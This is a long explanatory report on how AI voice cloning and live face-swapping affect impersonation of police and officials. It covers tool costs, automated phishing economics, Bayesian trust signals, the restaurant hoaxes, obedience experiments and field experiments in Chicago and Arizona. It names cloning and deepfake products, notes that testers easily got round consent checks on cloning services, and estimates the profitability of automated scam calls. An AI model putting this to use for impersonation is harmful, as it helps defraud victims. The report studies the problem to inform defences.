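# AI impersonation of officials: its effects on victims' compliance and on trust in genuine official contact

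## How people recognise an official, and what cheap imitation changes

Authority impersonation means posing as an official or a public body to get money, information or access. Much of it happens by telephone, where it is a form of voice phishing, which is fraud by call or voice message with the same aims. The practice is older than AI, but software can now copy a particular person's voice from a few seconds of recording, and swap one face for another during a live video call, at a price almost anyone can pay. People may obey false officials more often as a result, and they may also stop believing real ones. The evidence on compliance, meaning whether people do what the caller asks, varies in strength. Some researchers watched what people did, some had them act out a call, and others only asked what they would do.

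### The signals in an ordinary call

In a typical call, the caller gives a rank and surname, says that officers have arrested a fraud ring and found a large amount of cash, and explains that investigators are interviewing possible victims. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of software that warns people about scams, showed participants a similar scripted call in an experiment, including the phrase "voice-recorded phone interviews for suspected victims". Real police forces also telephone victims, so the person can't tell from the story alone whether the call is genuine and has to judge from whatever else comes with it.

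A trust signal is any feature of a contact that people take as evidence that the contact is genuine. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the example of an employee who follows instructions because the boss's voice on the phone sounds familiar. On a police call, the signals are the number on the display, the caller's voice and manner, the personal details the caller knows and, on video, a face and a uniform.

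People can see a caller's number before anyone speaks. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, reviewed more than 150 real phone scams and noted that many callers who claimed to be from the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, showed a Washington area code or a toll-free number. Some may have rented these numbers, while others used caller ID spoofing, which makes a false number or name appear on the receiving phone. In the researchers' own scam calls, a spoofed caller ID had a significant effect on whether people fell for the scam.

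A listener may recognise a particular person's voice, or may only feel that the speaker sounds like an officer. Few people have ever heard the officer who is calling them, so on most police calls they can judge the voice only by its accent, fluency and air of command. Software can imitate these too. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 50 British listeners each rated 40 human and 40 AI-generated voices. In both, the listeners heard the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones. However, the sentences described a rainbow, and a commanding tone in a reading passage may not carry over to a demand for money.

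Personal details persuade because a stranger should not have them. The *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), made to a United States Senate committee, includes accounts from members of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. One member, with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work, fell for a caller who sounded like a nephew and knew family details. A parent in Minnesota heard a daughter crying on the line before an "officer" took over and told the parent to come at once. The familiar voice made the officer, whose own voice the parent could not check, more believable. These accounts are recollections, and a frightened parent can mistake a stranger's sobbing for a daughter's, so they do not establish that software produced the voices.

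People also receive several signals at once, such as a voice and a phone number. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested this combination with seven pairs of relatives or friends. Researchers cloned one person's voice in each pair and used it to call the other from what looked like the familiar number. The calls were highly persuasive, though fourteen volunteers are too few to estimate how often such calls would succeed.

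### What the software does and what it costs

A synthetic voice is computer-generated speech, and a voice clone is a synthetic voice made to sound like a particular person. *De-AntiFake* (2025) describes two ways of producing a clone. Text-to-speech software reads written words aloud in the target's voice. Voice conversion software changes the sound of the user's speech to match the target's voice while keeping the words. Both methods start with a sample of the target's speech, from which the software extracts a numerical description of their voice. A fraudster can use voice conversion to speak to a victim directly, while text-to-speech suits an automated caller.

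The Qwen team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) presents a model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio, works in ten languages and begins speaking about a tenth of a second after it receives text. The developers released it free under an open licence. *Beyond the Benchmark*, by Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), compared the model with three other cloning systems and found that it led on intelligibility but trailed on prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech.

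Ready-made services cost little more. Of six that researchers at Consumer Reports tried in 2025, two charged for a custom clone, $5 and $1, and the others charged nothing. The researchers used publicly available recordings of a colleague. According to Brookman, they easily made a clone with four of the services, which required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the user had the right to the voice. A fifth required a live recording, but NBC Miami reported that the testers easily got round this. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, launched a public awareness campaign that October, warning that such tools no longer require much technical skill or investment. A campaign has reasons to stress the danger, but the Consumer Reports test supports the warning.

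Live face replacement does for video what voice conversion does for sound. The software redraws the face in front of the camera, frame by frame, with another person's features, while keeping the user's own expressions, gaze and lighting. The result is a kind of deepfake, which is audio or video made or altered by AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The system in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) needed one picture of the person to be copied. It ran at 20 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card and stayed stable for up to ten minutes, which is long enough for many calls.

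Luo and colleagues had film and live streaming in mind, but criminals have their own face-swapping products. United Nations officials had identified more than ten such tools that criminals in Southeast Asia may be using, including to pose as police officers, according to a WIRED article that AI News reposted as *The ultra realistic AI face swapping platform driving romance scams* (2025). One product on sale, Haotian AI, works during Microsoft Teams, WhatsApp and Zoom calls, according to 404 Media's *The Chinese Deepfake Software Powering Scams*. beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World* recounts how a 404 Media reporter obtained a copy and found that the false face held while the reporter pinched a cheek, covered the nose and stroked the chin. An analysis of 17 face-swapping tools in the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026)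 found many of them imperfect and some already convincing in real time.

A telephone fraudster's larger expense has always been the callers, each of whom can hold only one conversation at a time. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the main present risk to the economics of automation rather than to any superhuman power to persuade. The team's own summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, estimates that human calling would lose $27 an hour at American wages, while automated calling would earn between $1 and $3 an hour with three of the six voice systems examined. The fraudster would also need between 226 and 655 days of uninterrupted calling to recover about $16,000 of development work. Automation saves less in poorer countries, where callers are paid less. Even so, calling that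 lost money at American wages now roughly breaks even, and the price of the software is more likely to fall than to rise.

### Two errors

A person who answers such a call may lose their savings by obeying a fake official. If they ignore a genuine one, they may miss a summons, incur a tax penalty or fail to act on a warning about a real fraud.

People who become more suspicious will obey fewer fake officials but also turn away more real ones, because they doubt every caller more. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with judgements under uncertainty, distinguishes between people's ability to tell genuine from fake and their threshold for how much evidence they need before accepting something as genuine. Raising the threshold only trades one error for the other. To reduce both, people need better evidence.

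The problem is worst when people cannot tell AI speech from human speech. In a small experiment with 22 listeners, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) found that most listeners mistook six of eight AI-generated scam clips for human speech and five of eight human recordings for AI.

### Odds, and two ways to spoil them

How much a trust signal is worth depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more often it appears with genuine contacts than with fake ones. The rule for using it is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

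odds that a contact is genuine = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the number of genuine contacts of that kind for every fake one, before the person considers the signal.

In an invented example, 1,000 people receive a call from someone who says they are a police officer, and 800 of the calls are genuine and 200 fake. The police station's number appears on the display in 95% of the genuine calls and 5% of the fake ones, which is 760 genuine calls and 10 fake ones. The odds that a call showing the number is genuine are therefore 76:1. The odds for all the calls were 4:1, so seeing the number multiplies them by 19, which is the likelihood ratio (95 ÷ 5).

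If spoofing becomes so easy that the number also appears on 95% of fake calls, the likelihood ratio drops to 1 and the odds stay at 4:1, the same as before the person looked at the display. The number no longer helps to identify genuine calls, even though those calls have not changed. If easier spoofing also draws in more fraudsters, and fake calls rise from 200 to 3,200, the prior odds become 1:4 and seeing the number does not improve them.

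| Invented case | Genuine calls showing the number | Fake calls showing the number | Odds that such a call is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 fakes, few show the number | 760 | 10 | 76:1 |
| 200 fakes, the number copied perfectly | 760 | 190 | 4:1 |
| 3,200 fakes, few show the number | 760 | 160 | 4.75:1 |
| 3,200 fakes, the number copied perfectly | 760 | 3,040 | 1:4 |

People tend to overlook the case with 3,200 fakes and few copied numbers. The signal is as reliable as before, but the odds are divided by 16 because there are 16 times as many fakes. In this example, perfect copying divides the odds by a further 19, so the two effects together divide them by 304.

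A weaker signal and a larger number of fakes are separate effects of cheap imitation, and they need different evidence. An experiment that fixes the number of calls each participant receives can measure how better imitation changes compliance, but not how many fraudsters cheap imitation has attracted. Complaint totals rise with both effects, so on their own they cannot show how much each contributes. The effects also need different remedies. Blocking fraudulent calls before they reach the phone improves the prior odds that a call is genuine, while a signal that fraudsters cannot copy restores the likelihood ratio.

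Real figures for either quantity are scarce, but *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) allows a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio of a familiar-sounding voice. The researchers used a commercial service to clone 220 speakers from two short recordings each, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener said yes to 100% of pairs from one speaker, 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices, and 83% of pairs that set a speaker beside that speaker's clone. A matching voice therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 9 against a similar-sounding stranger and about 1.2 against a clone. With prior odds of 4:1, hearing the right voice would have raised the odds to 36:1 before cloning, but raises them to less than 5:1 when an impostor can use a clone. The listeners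 heard short clips of strangers and were not told that some voices might be synthetic, so a warned listener who knows the speaker well may do better.

In an AP-NORC poll, 58% of American adults said that every day they see texts, calls, emails, or online messages or advertisements they suspect are scams (*Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 2026). The poll covers all kinds of fraud, and people's suspicions may be wrong, so it can't give the odds that a call claiming to be from the police is genuine. But it suggests that prior odds of 4:1 in favour of the caller would be a generous assumption for many people.

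In the invented example, better imitation can lead people either to obey more fakes or to ignore genuine officers. Suppose that obeying a fake does a person ten times as much harm as ignoring a genuine officer. Obeying then makes sense only when the odds that the caller is genuine are better than 10:1. When the station's number appears, the odds are 76:1, so sensible people obey. Across the city, 10 frauds succeed and 40 genuine officers are ignored because their number did not appear. Once fraudsters can copy the number perfectly, the odds fall to 4:1. If people don't notice and go on trusting the display, successful frauds rise from 10 to 190. If they do notice, sensible people ignore every call, including all 800 from real officers. The frauds then fail, but the police can no longer reach anyone by phone.

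That result assumes that the person must either obey or ignore the contact, but a person may also be able to check it. Out-of-band verification means checking a contact through a second channel that the person making the contact does not control, such as ringing the police station on a number from its official website. The check is only as reliable as that channel is independent, because a fraudster who controls it can confirm the story. Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026) describes fraudsters who take over a relative's social media account before they call, so that a family member who rings back through the account hears the cloned voice again. The parent in Minnesota had a more reliable channel, a location-sharing app that showed the daughter was at home.

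## A false police officer on the telephone: the American restaurant hoaxes and the obedience experiments

Between 1994 and 2004, a caller posing as a police officer phoned restaurants and shops across the United States and persuaded managers to detain and strip-search their own employees. Investigators believed one man made the calls. He spoke in an ordinary voice, often from a pay phone, and the people who obeyed him could not see him. The calls show what a claim of authority could achieve before AI imitation existed, so they are a baseline for judging what the technology adds.

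### The calls

By the spring of 2004 Dan Jablonski, a former FBI agent whom a fast-food chain had hired to investigate, had documented about 70 calls, according to CBS News' *Strip-Search Hoaxer*. Later press reports counted more than 70 calls in 30 states. Judge Acree of the Kentucky Court of Appeals wrote in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (2009) that the caller had succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's alone. He also targeted Taco Bell, Wendy's, Burger King, Applebee's and others, sometimes posing as a company official instead of a policeman. Most of the people searched were employees, but in March 2004 a Taco Bell manager in Arizona searched a 17-year-old customer. Police forces were slow to connect the cases, partly because embarrassed restaurants kept quiet.

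These totals do not give a success rate, because few people report a hoax that fails, and the lawsuits, newspaper reports and police files Jablonski drew on mostly contain calls that worked. In October 2003, for example, the caller persuaded staff at an Applebee's near Salt Lake City to make a 42-year-old waitress undress. Sheriff's deputies then learned that he had also called two other local Applebee's, where employees dismissed him, according to Deseret News' *restaurant falls for strip search prank* (2003). To count both successes and failures, researchers have to place the calls themselves, as teams in Chicago and Arizona later did.

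In the Utah call, the personal details in the caller's story came from the staff themselves. He asked the employee who answered to name and describe all the waitresses, then picked one of them as the suspect. He was calling collect, at the restaurant's expense, which should have made the staff suspicious. A sheriff's deputy told the newspaper that police never conduct an investigation that way. The caller threatened to have the other employees arrested if they refused.

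### Mount Washington, April 2004

The best-documented call reached a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004 and lasted more than three hours. An office camera recorded what happened. The account below follows Acree's judgment and ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* (2006).

| The caller's request | The response |
|---|---|
| Identify an employee who fits the description of a thief | The assistant manager decided that it fitted an 18-year-old colleague |
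| Have her choose between a search in the office and arrest | The employee protested her innocence, then agreed to the search |
| Take her phone, keys and other belongings | The assistant manager took them |
| Have her undress, and remove her clothes from the room | The assistant manager did so, leaving her an apron |
| Have a male cook guard her and make her drop the apron | The cook refused, told the assistant manager that this was unacceptable, and went back to work |
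| Bring in the assistant manager's fiancé, who did not work there | He came, obeyed increasingly abusive orders for nearly two hours, and sexually assaulted the employee |
| Have a maintenance worker take over | He refused and told the assistant manager what the caller wanted |

The caller's requests escalated gradually. Someone who had already taken a colleague's keys because a supposed officer told them to had less reason to refuse the next demand, because stopping would have meant admitting that the earlier steps were wrong. The two men who refused had taken none of those steps and heard an extreme request almost immediately. The fiancé had taken none of them either, but he obeyed. He came because his partner, who plainly believed the caller was an officer, had asked him to.

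The cook refused to go along with the caller, but he neither called the police nor challenged the caller's identity, so the employee remained in the office for at least two more hours. The call ended when the assistant manager phoned her boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line all along, and learned that the boss had been asleep. This out-of-band verification exposed the hoax in one short conversation.

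The caller could not see the room or stop anyone from leaving it, so he used people who were there. Acree observed that the young employee faced both the false authority of the police and the real authority of her supervisors. The employee said she begged the assistant manager for help each time the manager came in, which the assistant manager denied.

### Who paid for it

The fiancé admitted sexual abuse and other offences, and a court gave him a five-year prison sentence. The assistant manager lost her job and received probation for unlawful imprisonment after entering an Alford plea, in which a defendant does not admit guilt but accepts that the evidence would support a conviction. Police traced the call to a supermarket pay phone in Florida and arrested a prison guard. They said a shop's video showed him buying the calling card used for the call. A jury acquitted him of every charge in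 October 2006, and no court has established who the caller was. Associated Press (2006) reported that the prosecutor still considered him a suspect in other cases and said the calls had apparently stopped after his arrest.

Prosecutors elsewhere disagreed about whether a deceived manager was an offender or a victim. A Burger King manager in Odessa, Texas, paid a $500 fine, while a jury in South Dakota acquitted a Hardee's assistant manager of kidnapping and rape. Police in Massachusetts brought no charges against Wendy's managers, and an officer told CBS News that police "felt they were victims, too".

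The Kentucky employee sued McDonald's, and the assistant manager also brought a claim against it. In 2007 a jury awarded the employee about $1.1 million in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, and the assistant manager $100,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages. ABA Journal's *Appeals Court OKs $5M in Punitives for Victim of Phone Hoax* reported that the appeals court upheld the employee's award and cut the assistant manager's punitive damages to $400,000. McDonald's settled the case a few months later, according to Horvitz & Levy's *McDonald’s Settles Case Involving Punitive Damages for Strip Search* (2010).

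The case depended largely on what the company had told its staff. In ABC News' *McDonald's Response* (2005), McDonald's quoted a passage from its operations manual in which it forbade staff to search anyone, told them that no genuine police force would ask them to, and instructed them to ring the local police if a caller did. The company said it had also given managers guidance about such calls before 2004. The employees ABC News interviewed did not recall seeing the warning. Acree concluded that the evidence supported a finding that corporate managers had deliberately chosen not to warn or train restaurant staff, and that proper training would have prevented further successful hoaxes. The rule in the manual would have exposed the caller at his first request to search someone, but only to an assistant manager who had it in mind during the call.

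### Authority in the laboratory and on the street

Acree noted that the expert witnesses in the Kentucky case agreed that a strong instinct to obey perceived authority had led people to obey the caller. That view owes much to the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram, who began his obedience experiments in 1961.

Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each acted as a "Teacher" who was to give a "Learner" an electric shock for every mistake, using a machine with 30 switches that rose from 15 to 450 volts. The Learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. In the best-known version, the Learner sat out of sight and the volunteers heard recorded protests, including a demand at 150 volts to be let out. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used up to four set phrases, beginning with "please continue". Psychiatrists had predicted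 that about one person in a thousand would reach 450 volts. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) recounts that 26 of the 40 volunteers (65%) did.

That 65% is a poor guide to how often people obey in general. Milgram adjusted his procedure to produce high compliance, according to a historical account cited in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of classic psychology experiments. Across the 30 or so versions he ran, the share of volunteers who reached 450 volts varied from none to nearly all, and most overall stopped earlier. But fraudsters adjust their procedures too. The restaurant caller had ten years to find out which openings worked, so Milgram's figure may be a better guide to how often people obey a practised impostor than an average one.

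Milgram's 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, describes a version of the experiment that bears directly on the hoaxes. The experimenter gave the first instructions in person, then left the room and gave the rest by telephone. Only nine volunteers, about a fifth, continued to the highest voltage. Several lied to him, saying that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. Some who had refused over the telephone gave way when he returned. The volunteers had already met him, so doubt about his identity cannot explain the drop in obedience; he had less influence over people when he was out of the room.

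A hospital study by Charles Hofling and colleagues, published in 1966, seems to contradict this. A stranger rang 22 wards, said he was a doctor, and told the nurse on duty to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. Hospital rules also barred doctors from prescribing by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the drug, which was harmless, before an observer stopped them. Of 12 other nurses who were only told about the situation, ten said they would have refused. A survey that asks people whether they would obey a false officer could underestimate compliance by a similar margin.

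Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried to repeat the result in 1977 and got the opposite. They used Valium, which the nurses knew well, had the caller give the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and left the nurses free to talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 went ahead with the overdose. The two studies differed in several ways, and it is not possible to say which mattered most, but the nurses in the second could recognise a dangerous order from their own knowledge and could ask somebody else. The assistant manager in Mount Washington had neither advantage until she rang her boss.

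The main difference between Hofling's nurses and Milgram's telephone volunteers is that the nurses had less to overcome. Nurses routinely give pills on a doctor's word, and no patient was crying out, whereas Milgram's volunteers heard a man begging to be released. A voice on the telephone may be enough to get someone to do something that feels routine, but much less effective once the request becomes disturbing. If so, it makes sense for a caller to begin with a request that sounds like ordinary police business, as the restaurant caller did.

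Leonard Bickman tested the effect of a uniform alone in 1974. Researchers dressed as a guard, as a milkman or in ordinary clothes stopped pedestrians in Brooklyn and gave them small orders, such as picking up a paper bag. People obeyed the guard more often than the other two. In a second experiment, the researcher told passers-by to give a stranger a coin for a parking meter. About nine in ten obeyed the guard and about four in ten obeyed the man in ordinary clothes, and it made little difference whether the researcher stayed to watch or walked away before they could respond. Bickman concluded that the uniform worked by making the order seem legitimate. People obeyed the guard even though guards have no power to give such orders, but the coin cost them very little.

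In 2009, more than forty years after Milgram's experiments, Jerry Burger tested whether people would still obey. For ethical reasons he stopped every session at 150 volts, the point at which the Learner first asks to be released. Of 40 volunteers, 28 (70%) were ready to go on, against 33 of 40 in Milgram's version. Of those 33, 26 continued to 450 volts, so Burger inferred that willingness to pass 150 volts was a fair sign of how far his own volunteers would have gone, though he did not test this directly.

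### Deference or shared purpose

Milgram explained his results by proposing an "agentic state", in which people who accept an authority stop thinking of themselves as responsible for what they do, concentrate on carrying out instructions well and lose sight of the consequences. The fiancé in Kentucky spoke in these terms when he testified that the caller "had control of his mind".

Haslam and Reicher (2012) reject this account in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*. They argue that people follow an authority when they identify with it and believe in its purpose, a position they call engaged followership. Milgram's volunteers thought they were advancing science. Obedience fell when the study moved from Yale to ordinary commercial premises, which gave it less scientific prestige.

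Much of their case rests on the experimenter's four phrases. The second, "the experiment requires that you continue", appeals to a purpose. The fourth, "you have no other choice, you must continue", is an order, and almost every volunteer who heard it refused, including all of those in Burger's study. But the experimenter only used the fourth phrase on people who had already resisted the other three, so their refusal might reflect stubbornness more than the wording. A later experiment gave different volunteers different phrases from the start, and the order was again the least effective. That experiment asked people to assign unflattering descriptions to groups, which is very different from giving electric shocks.

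To test the idea on the original procedure, Haslam and colleagues had 14 professional actors develop characters and then act out five versions of it in role, without knowing what the study was about. All of them went beyond 150 volts, and nearly all refused after the direct order. Those who identified more with the experimenter than with the Learner gave higher shocks. The sample was very small and the compliance was role-played. The researchers also measured identification in interviews afterwards, when the actors may have adjusted their accounts to fit what they had done.

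The two explanations imply different things about how a fake official succeeds. If people simply defer to signs of rank, a false officer should succeed by sounding and looking like an officer. Curt orders should work as well as explanations, and software that copies those signs more closely should raise compliance with almost any request. If people need to share the purpose, the story matters more than the voice. The impostor has to offer a goal the victim wants to share, such as catching a thief or protecting other customers, and a bare command may put the victim off. A cloned voice would then help mainly by making the story easier to believe, and people who dislike or distrust the police would be harder to deceive.

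The restaurant calls fit the second account better than the experts' testimony suggests. The caller always gave a reason, usually a theft from a customer, and asked managers to help with an investigation. "I thought I was doing what I was supposed to be doing," the assistant manager told ABC News. A lawyer who had defended about 20 franchise owners in such cases also thought the managers wanted to help. But people facing trial or a lawsuit have good reason to describe themselves as either well-meaning or powerless, so their later statements cannot settle which account is right.

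Neither account gives fear much of a role, but the caller also relied on it. He threatened the Utah staff with arrest, and the deputy who investigated thought this was why they gave in. Milgram's volunteers risked only the experimenter's disapproval by leaving. A person who obeys a false police officer to stay out of jail need not defer to the police or share their aims. They only have to believe that the threat is real, so better imitation should help the impostor whichever account is right.

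### What a face might restore

Milgram's telephone result suggests a reason to worry about video that has little to do with whether victims can detect a fake. The experimenter lost most of his influence when he left the room and gave orders by telephone, although nobody doubted who he was, so his presence itself evidently mattered. A live video call restores part of that presence, because the victim has to refuse an apparent officer face to face and the officer can watch what the victim does.

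The hypothesis is that a distant voice weakens authority and a live video of an official restores some of it. If so, an impostor on video should obtain more compliance than the same impostor on the telephone, and the difference should be largest for requests that people resist. Video could hardly have increased compliance among Hofling's nurses, since 21 of 22 obeyed a voice. Far fewer people would probably hand over their savings on request, and criminals in India already stage false police stations on video calls to make people do so.

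None of these experiments tests the hypothesis. Milgram compared an experimenter in the room with the same experimenter on the telephone, but never put him on a screen. The experimenter's authority was also genuine, and he asked people to hurt someone else, whereas most fraudsters want the victim's own money. Bickman's guard and Burger's experimenter gave their orders face to face, and Hofling's caller spoke only by telephone. According to Haslam and colleagues, when researchers repeated Milgram's study with a computer-generated Learner, volunteers behaved much as they had towards a person. That suggests people can respond to an artificial figure as if it were real, but the artificial figure was the victim, not the one giving orders.

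The results so far also leave it unclear which part of an authority's presence matters. The volunteers who lied about the voltage could do so because the experimenter could not see them, which suggests that surveillance matters. But Bickman's pedestrians obeyed a guard who had left almost as readily as one who stayed, so the uniform may matter more. An impostor could exploit surveillance without AI by insisting that the victim keep a camera on. If the uniform matters more, a costume might work as well as a deepfake, unless the victim knows the official's face.

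Video could even make the impostor less convincing. It shows the victim a room, a badge and a moving face, any of which may look wrong, and many people will find it odd that a police officer wants a video call. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear the same script by voice call, by video call or in person, and record what they did.

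## Researchers who posed as officials: field experiments in Chicago and Arizona

Two American research teams tested how often impersonating an official works by calling selected people without warning them. In Chicago in 2021, a live caller claimed to work for a federal retirement agency. In Arizona in 2017, an automatic dialler played messages supposedly from the tax authority or the recipient's employer. Both teams observed what people did, and neither asked for money.

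### Chicago: an agency that did not exist

In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) contacted 644 members of the Rush Memory and Aging Project, which has followed the health of older people in and around Chicago since 1997. On average, the participants were almost 86 years old and had 16 years of education. Most were white women, and 82 had dementia.

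The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" that supposedly looked after files essential to Social Security, the American state pension, and Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. In early October 2021 they sent everyone on the list a letter about a possible breach of their account, telling them to confirm their details through a toll-free number or a website. They sent a second letter in November, and also emailed the message to the 223 people whose email addresses they knew. From 11 October a live agent made two attempts to phone each person, mentioned suspicious activity on the account and asked whether they had authorised the change.

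The researchers sorted people by what happened on the telephone.

| Group | What the person did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No engagement | Neither answered nor rang the toll-free number | 441 (68.5%) |
| Engagement | Spoke to the agent but questioned the call or refused to cooperate, and gave nothing away | 97 (15.1%) |
| Conversion | Spoke without scepticism, or confirmed that they had not changed their details, or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number | 106 (16.4%) |

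The 16.4% in the conversion group is a share of all 644 people on the list. Only 203 of them spoke to the agent, and just over half of those fell into that group. About 12% of the 644 shared personal information and close to 5% gave the four digits, or roughly 38% and 15% of the people who spoke to the agent.

"Conversion" is a loose measure of compliance. A person who said only that they had not changed their address counted as converted, although that would be a sensible thing to tell a genuine agency. Whether people gave the four digits is a better measure of harm, because criminals can use them for identity fraud.

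Seventeen people called the toll-free number, and 12 of them converted, compared with 94 of the 186 who answered a call from the agent. The group of callers was small, and they had probably partly believed the letter already. Some may also have thought that calling was a way to check the letter, but it was not out-of-band verification, because the number came from the letter and led back to the impostor.

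Email did much less. Of the 223 people who received one, 143 opened it and eight clicked the link.

The sceptics scored highest on financial literacy, answering 80% of the questions correctly, against 75% in the group that never engaged and 73% in the conversion group. They also had the best cognitive scores, although only the gap between them and the people who never engaged was clear. Four per cent of the sceptics had dementia, compared with 14% in each of the other groups. The conversion group was the least aware of scams, scoring 2.55 on a seven-point scale where higher scores mean less awareness, while the other groups scored about 2.2. When the researchers left out people with dementia, only the difference in scam awareness remained statistically significant.

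Age, education, income, loneliness and a general measure of trust did not distinguish the groups. The difference in scam awareness was small compared with the variation within each group, so awareness would be a poor predictor of future victims. A single round of measurements also cannot show that teaching people about scams would have made them more sceptical.

Yu and colleagues think their figures are too low, because real fraudsters use the names of real agencies and apply more pressure, and because their participants were unusually well educated. That is plausible, but the letter may have raised the figures by preparing people for the call, and members of a long-running health study may be more used than most people to answering an institution's questions. The researchers compare their result with a survey estimate that one in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment is defrauded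 each year. The survey counted frauds over a year, but the experiment counted responses to one approach, so the gap between the two figures does not show how many frauds go unreported.

### Arizona: ten versions of a recorded call

Tu and colleagues randomly selected 3,000 work numbers from Arizona State University's staff and faculty directory and assigned 300 to each of ten versions of a scam. A dialler called the numbers during office hours over one week in late March 2017. Anyone who pressed 1 to speak to an agent was then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number.

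The researchers varied seven features of the calls. Testing every combination would have taken 384 groups, so they set a standard version and compared most features one at a time. The standard version was a call about a tax lawsuit, supposedly from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It came from a Washington number and used a synthetic male voice with an American accent.

| Claimed caller and story | Number shown | Voice | Entered a digit | "Possibly tricked" |
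|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS, lawsuit (standard version) | Washington | Synthetic, male | 6 | 2 |
| IRS, lawsuit | Toll-free | Synthetic, male | 15 | 12 |
| IRS, lawsuit | Local | Synthetic, male | 8 | 6 |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington | Synthetic, female | 13 | 10 |
| IRS, unclaimed refund | Washington | Synthetic, male | 2 | 1 |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington | Human, male, American accent | 8 | 6 |
| IRS, lawsuit | Washington | Human, male, Indian accent | 9 | 3 |
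| Employer, pay withheld | Local | Synthetic, male | 30 | 21 |
| Employer, pay withheld | Local, with a caller name | Synthetic, male | 35 | 31 |
| Employer, bonus | Local | Synthetic, male | 22 | 18 |

In all, 256 people pressed 1 and 148 (4.9%) entered at least one digit. Most calls reached voicemail, and the researchers do not report how many people heard the message live. The rates therefore measure a fraudster's success per number dialled, but are weak evidence of how a person responds after listening.

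For ethical reasons the researchers did not record which digits people pressed, and a few people said they had entered false ones. To allow for this, the researchers subtracted the 37 people who said in a short survey afterwards that the scam had not convinced them, and called the remaining 111 "possibly tricked". Only 72 of the 148 answered that question, 35 of whom said the scam had convinced them. The 111 therefore include all 76 who did not answer, so the figure is probably too high. On the other hand, some of those who said they were not convinced may have been saving face, since they had just learned that the call was a trick.

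Who the caller claimed to be made the largest difference. Two IRS versions possibly tricked 3 people in 600, while two employer versions possibly tricked 39 in 600. Those IRS calls showed a Washington number and the employer calls a local one, so part of the gap might come from the number. But the IRS version with a local number possibly tricked only 6 people in 300, against 21 in 300 for the employer version about withheld pay.

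Staff expectations explain the payroll call's greater success better than deference to authority does, since the IRS has far more power over most people than a payroll office. Staff expected to hear from their employer but did not expect a recorded call from the IRS, whose name fraudsters were already known to misuse. In Bayesian terms, the prior odds that a payroll call was genuine were much higher. The payroll message also mentioned the next Friday's pay, which matched the university's public calendar.

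Threats worked little better than rewards. Calls threatening a lawsuit or withheld pay possibly tricked 23 of 600 people, and calls offering a refund or a bonus possibly tricked 19 of 600. The restaurant caller's threats of arrest seem to have mattered a good deal, but his listeners already thought he was a police officer. Hardly anyone believed the caller was from the IRS, so the threat of legal action carried little force.

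The comparison between a recorded human voice and a synthetic one is the most relevant to AI, but it is weak evidence. The human voice possibly tricked 6 people in 300 and the synthetic voice 2. Eight people entered a digit after hearing the human voice, and six after the synthetic one. Both differences are small enough that they could easily be chance. The researchers also made this comparison with the lawsuit story, which so few people believed that a better voice had little chance to help. All three employer versions used a synthetic voice from 2017, and between 22 and 35 people in every 300 still entered digits. A synthetic voice of that period evidently did not stop people from complying when the story suited them.

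### What the caller ID did

In their abstract, Tu and colleagues name spoofed caller ID as a key factor with a significant effect on whether people revealed their Social Security number, but their own tests do not support this. The relevant comparison is between the two versions of the call about withheld pay, only one of which displayed a caller name, "W-2 Administration", after the American wage tax form. The version with the name possibly tricked 31 people, and the version without it 21. If the name had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. Before the survey adjustment, the gap was half as large, with 35 and 30 people entering a digit.

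The evidence for an effect of area code was somewhat stronger. Calls from a toll-free number possibly tricked 12 people, compared with 2 for calls from a Washington number, and the difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing seven hypotheses. The difference in the simpler count of people who entered a digit, 15 against 6, would not remain significant after the same correction.

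The researchers displayed only their own numbers, and people who rang back reached the experiment's recording. The false name appeared because the university's telephone office had added one of these numbers to its internal directory at the researchers' request. A fraudster would have had to spoof a number already listed there. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the effects of a misleading name and area code, but no direct evidence about the case that worries police forces most, in which a police station's genuine number appears on the screen.

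Tu and colleagues nevertheless recommend authenticated caller ID as a countermeasure. In one form, signed caller ID, a phone company makes a cryptographically signed statement about the caller's right to use the number shown. All ten versions would probably have passed this check, since the researchers had the right to use their numbers. Signed caller ID could stop a fraudster from faking the payroll office's number, but not from renting a new number and claiming to be the payroll office.

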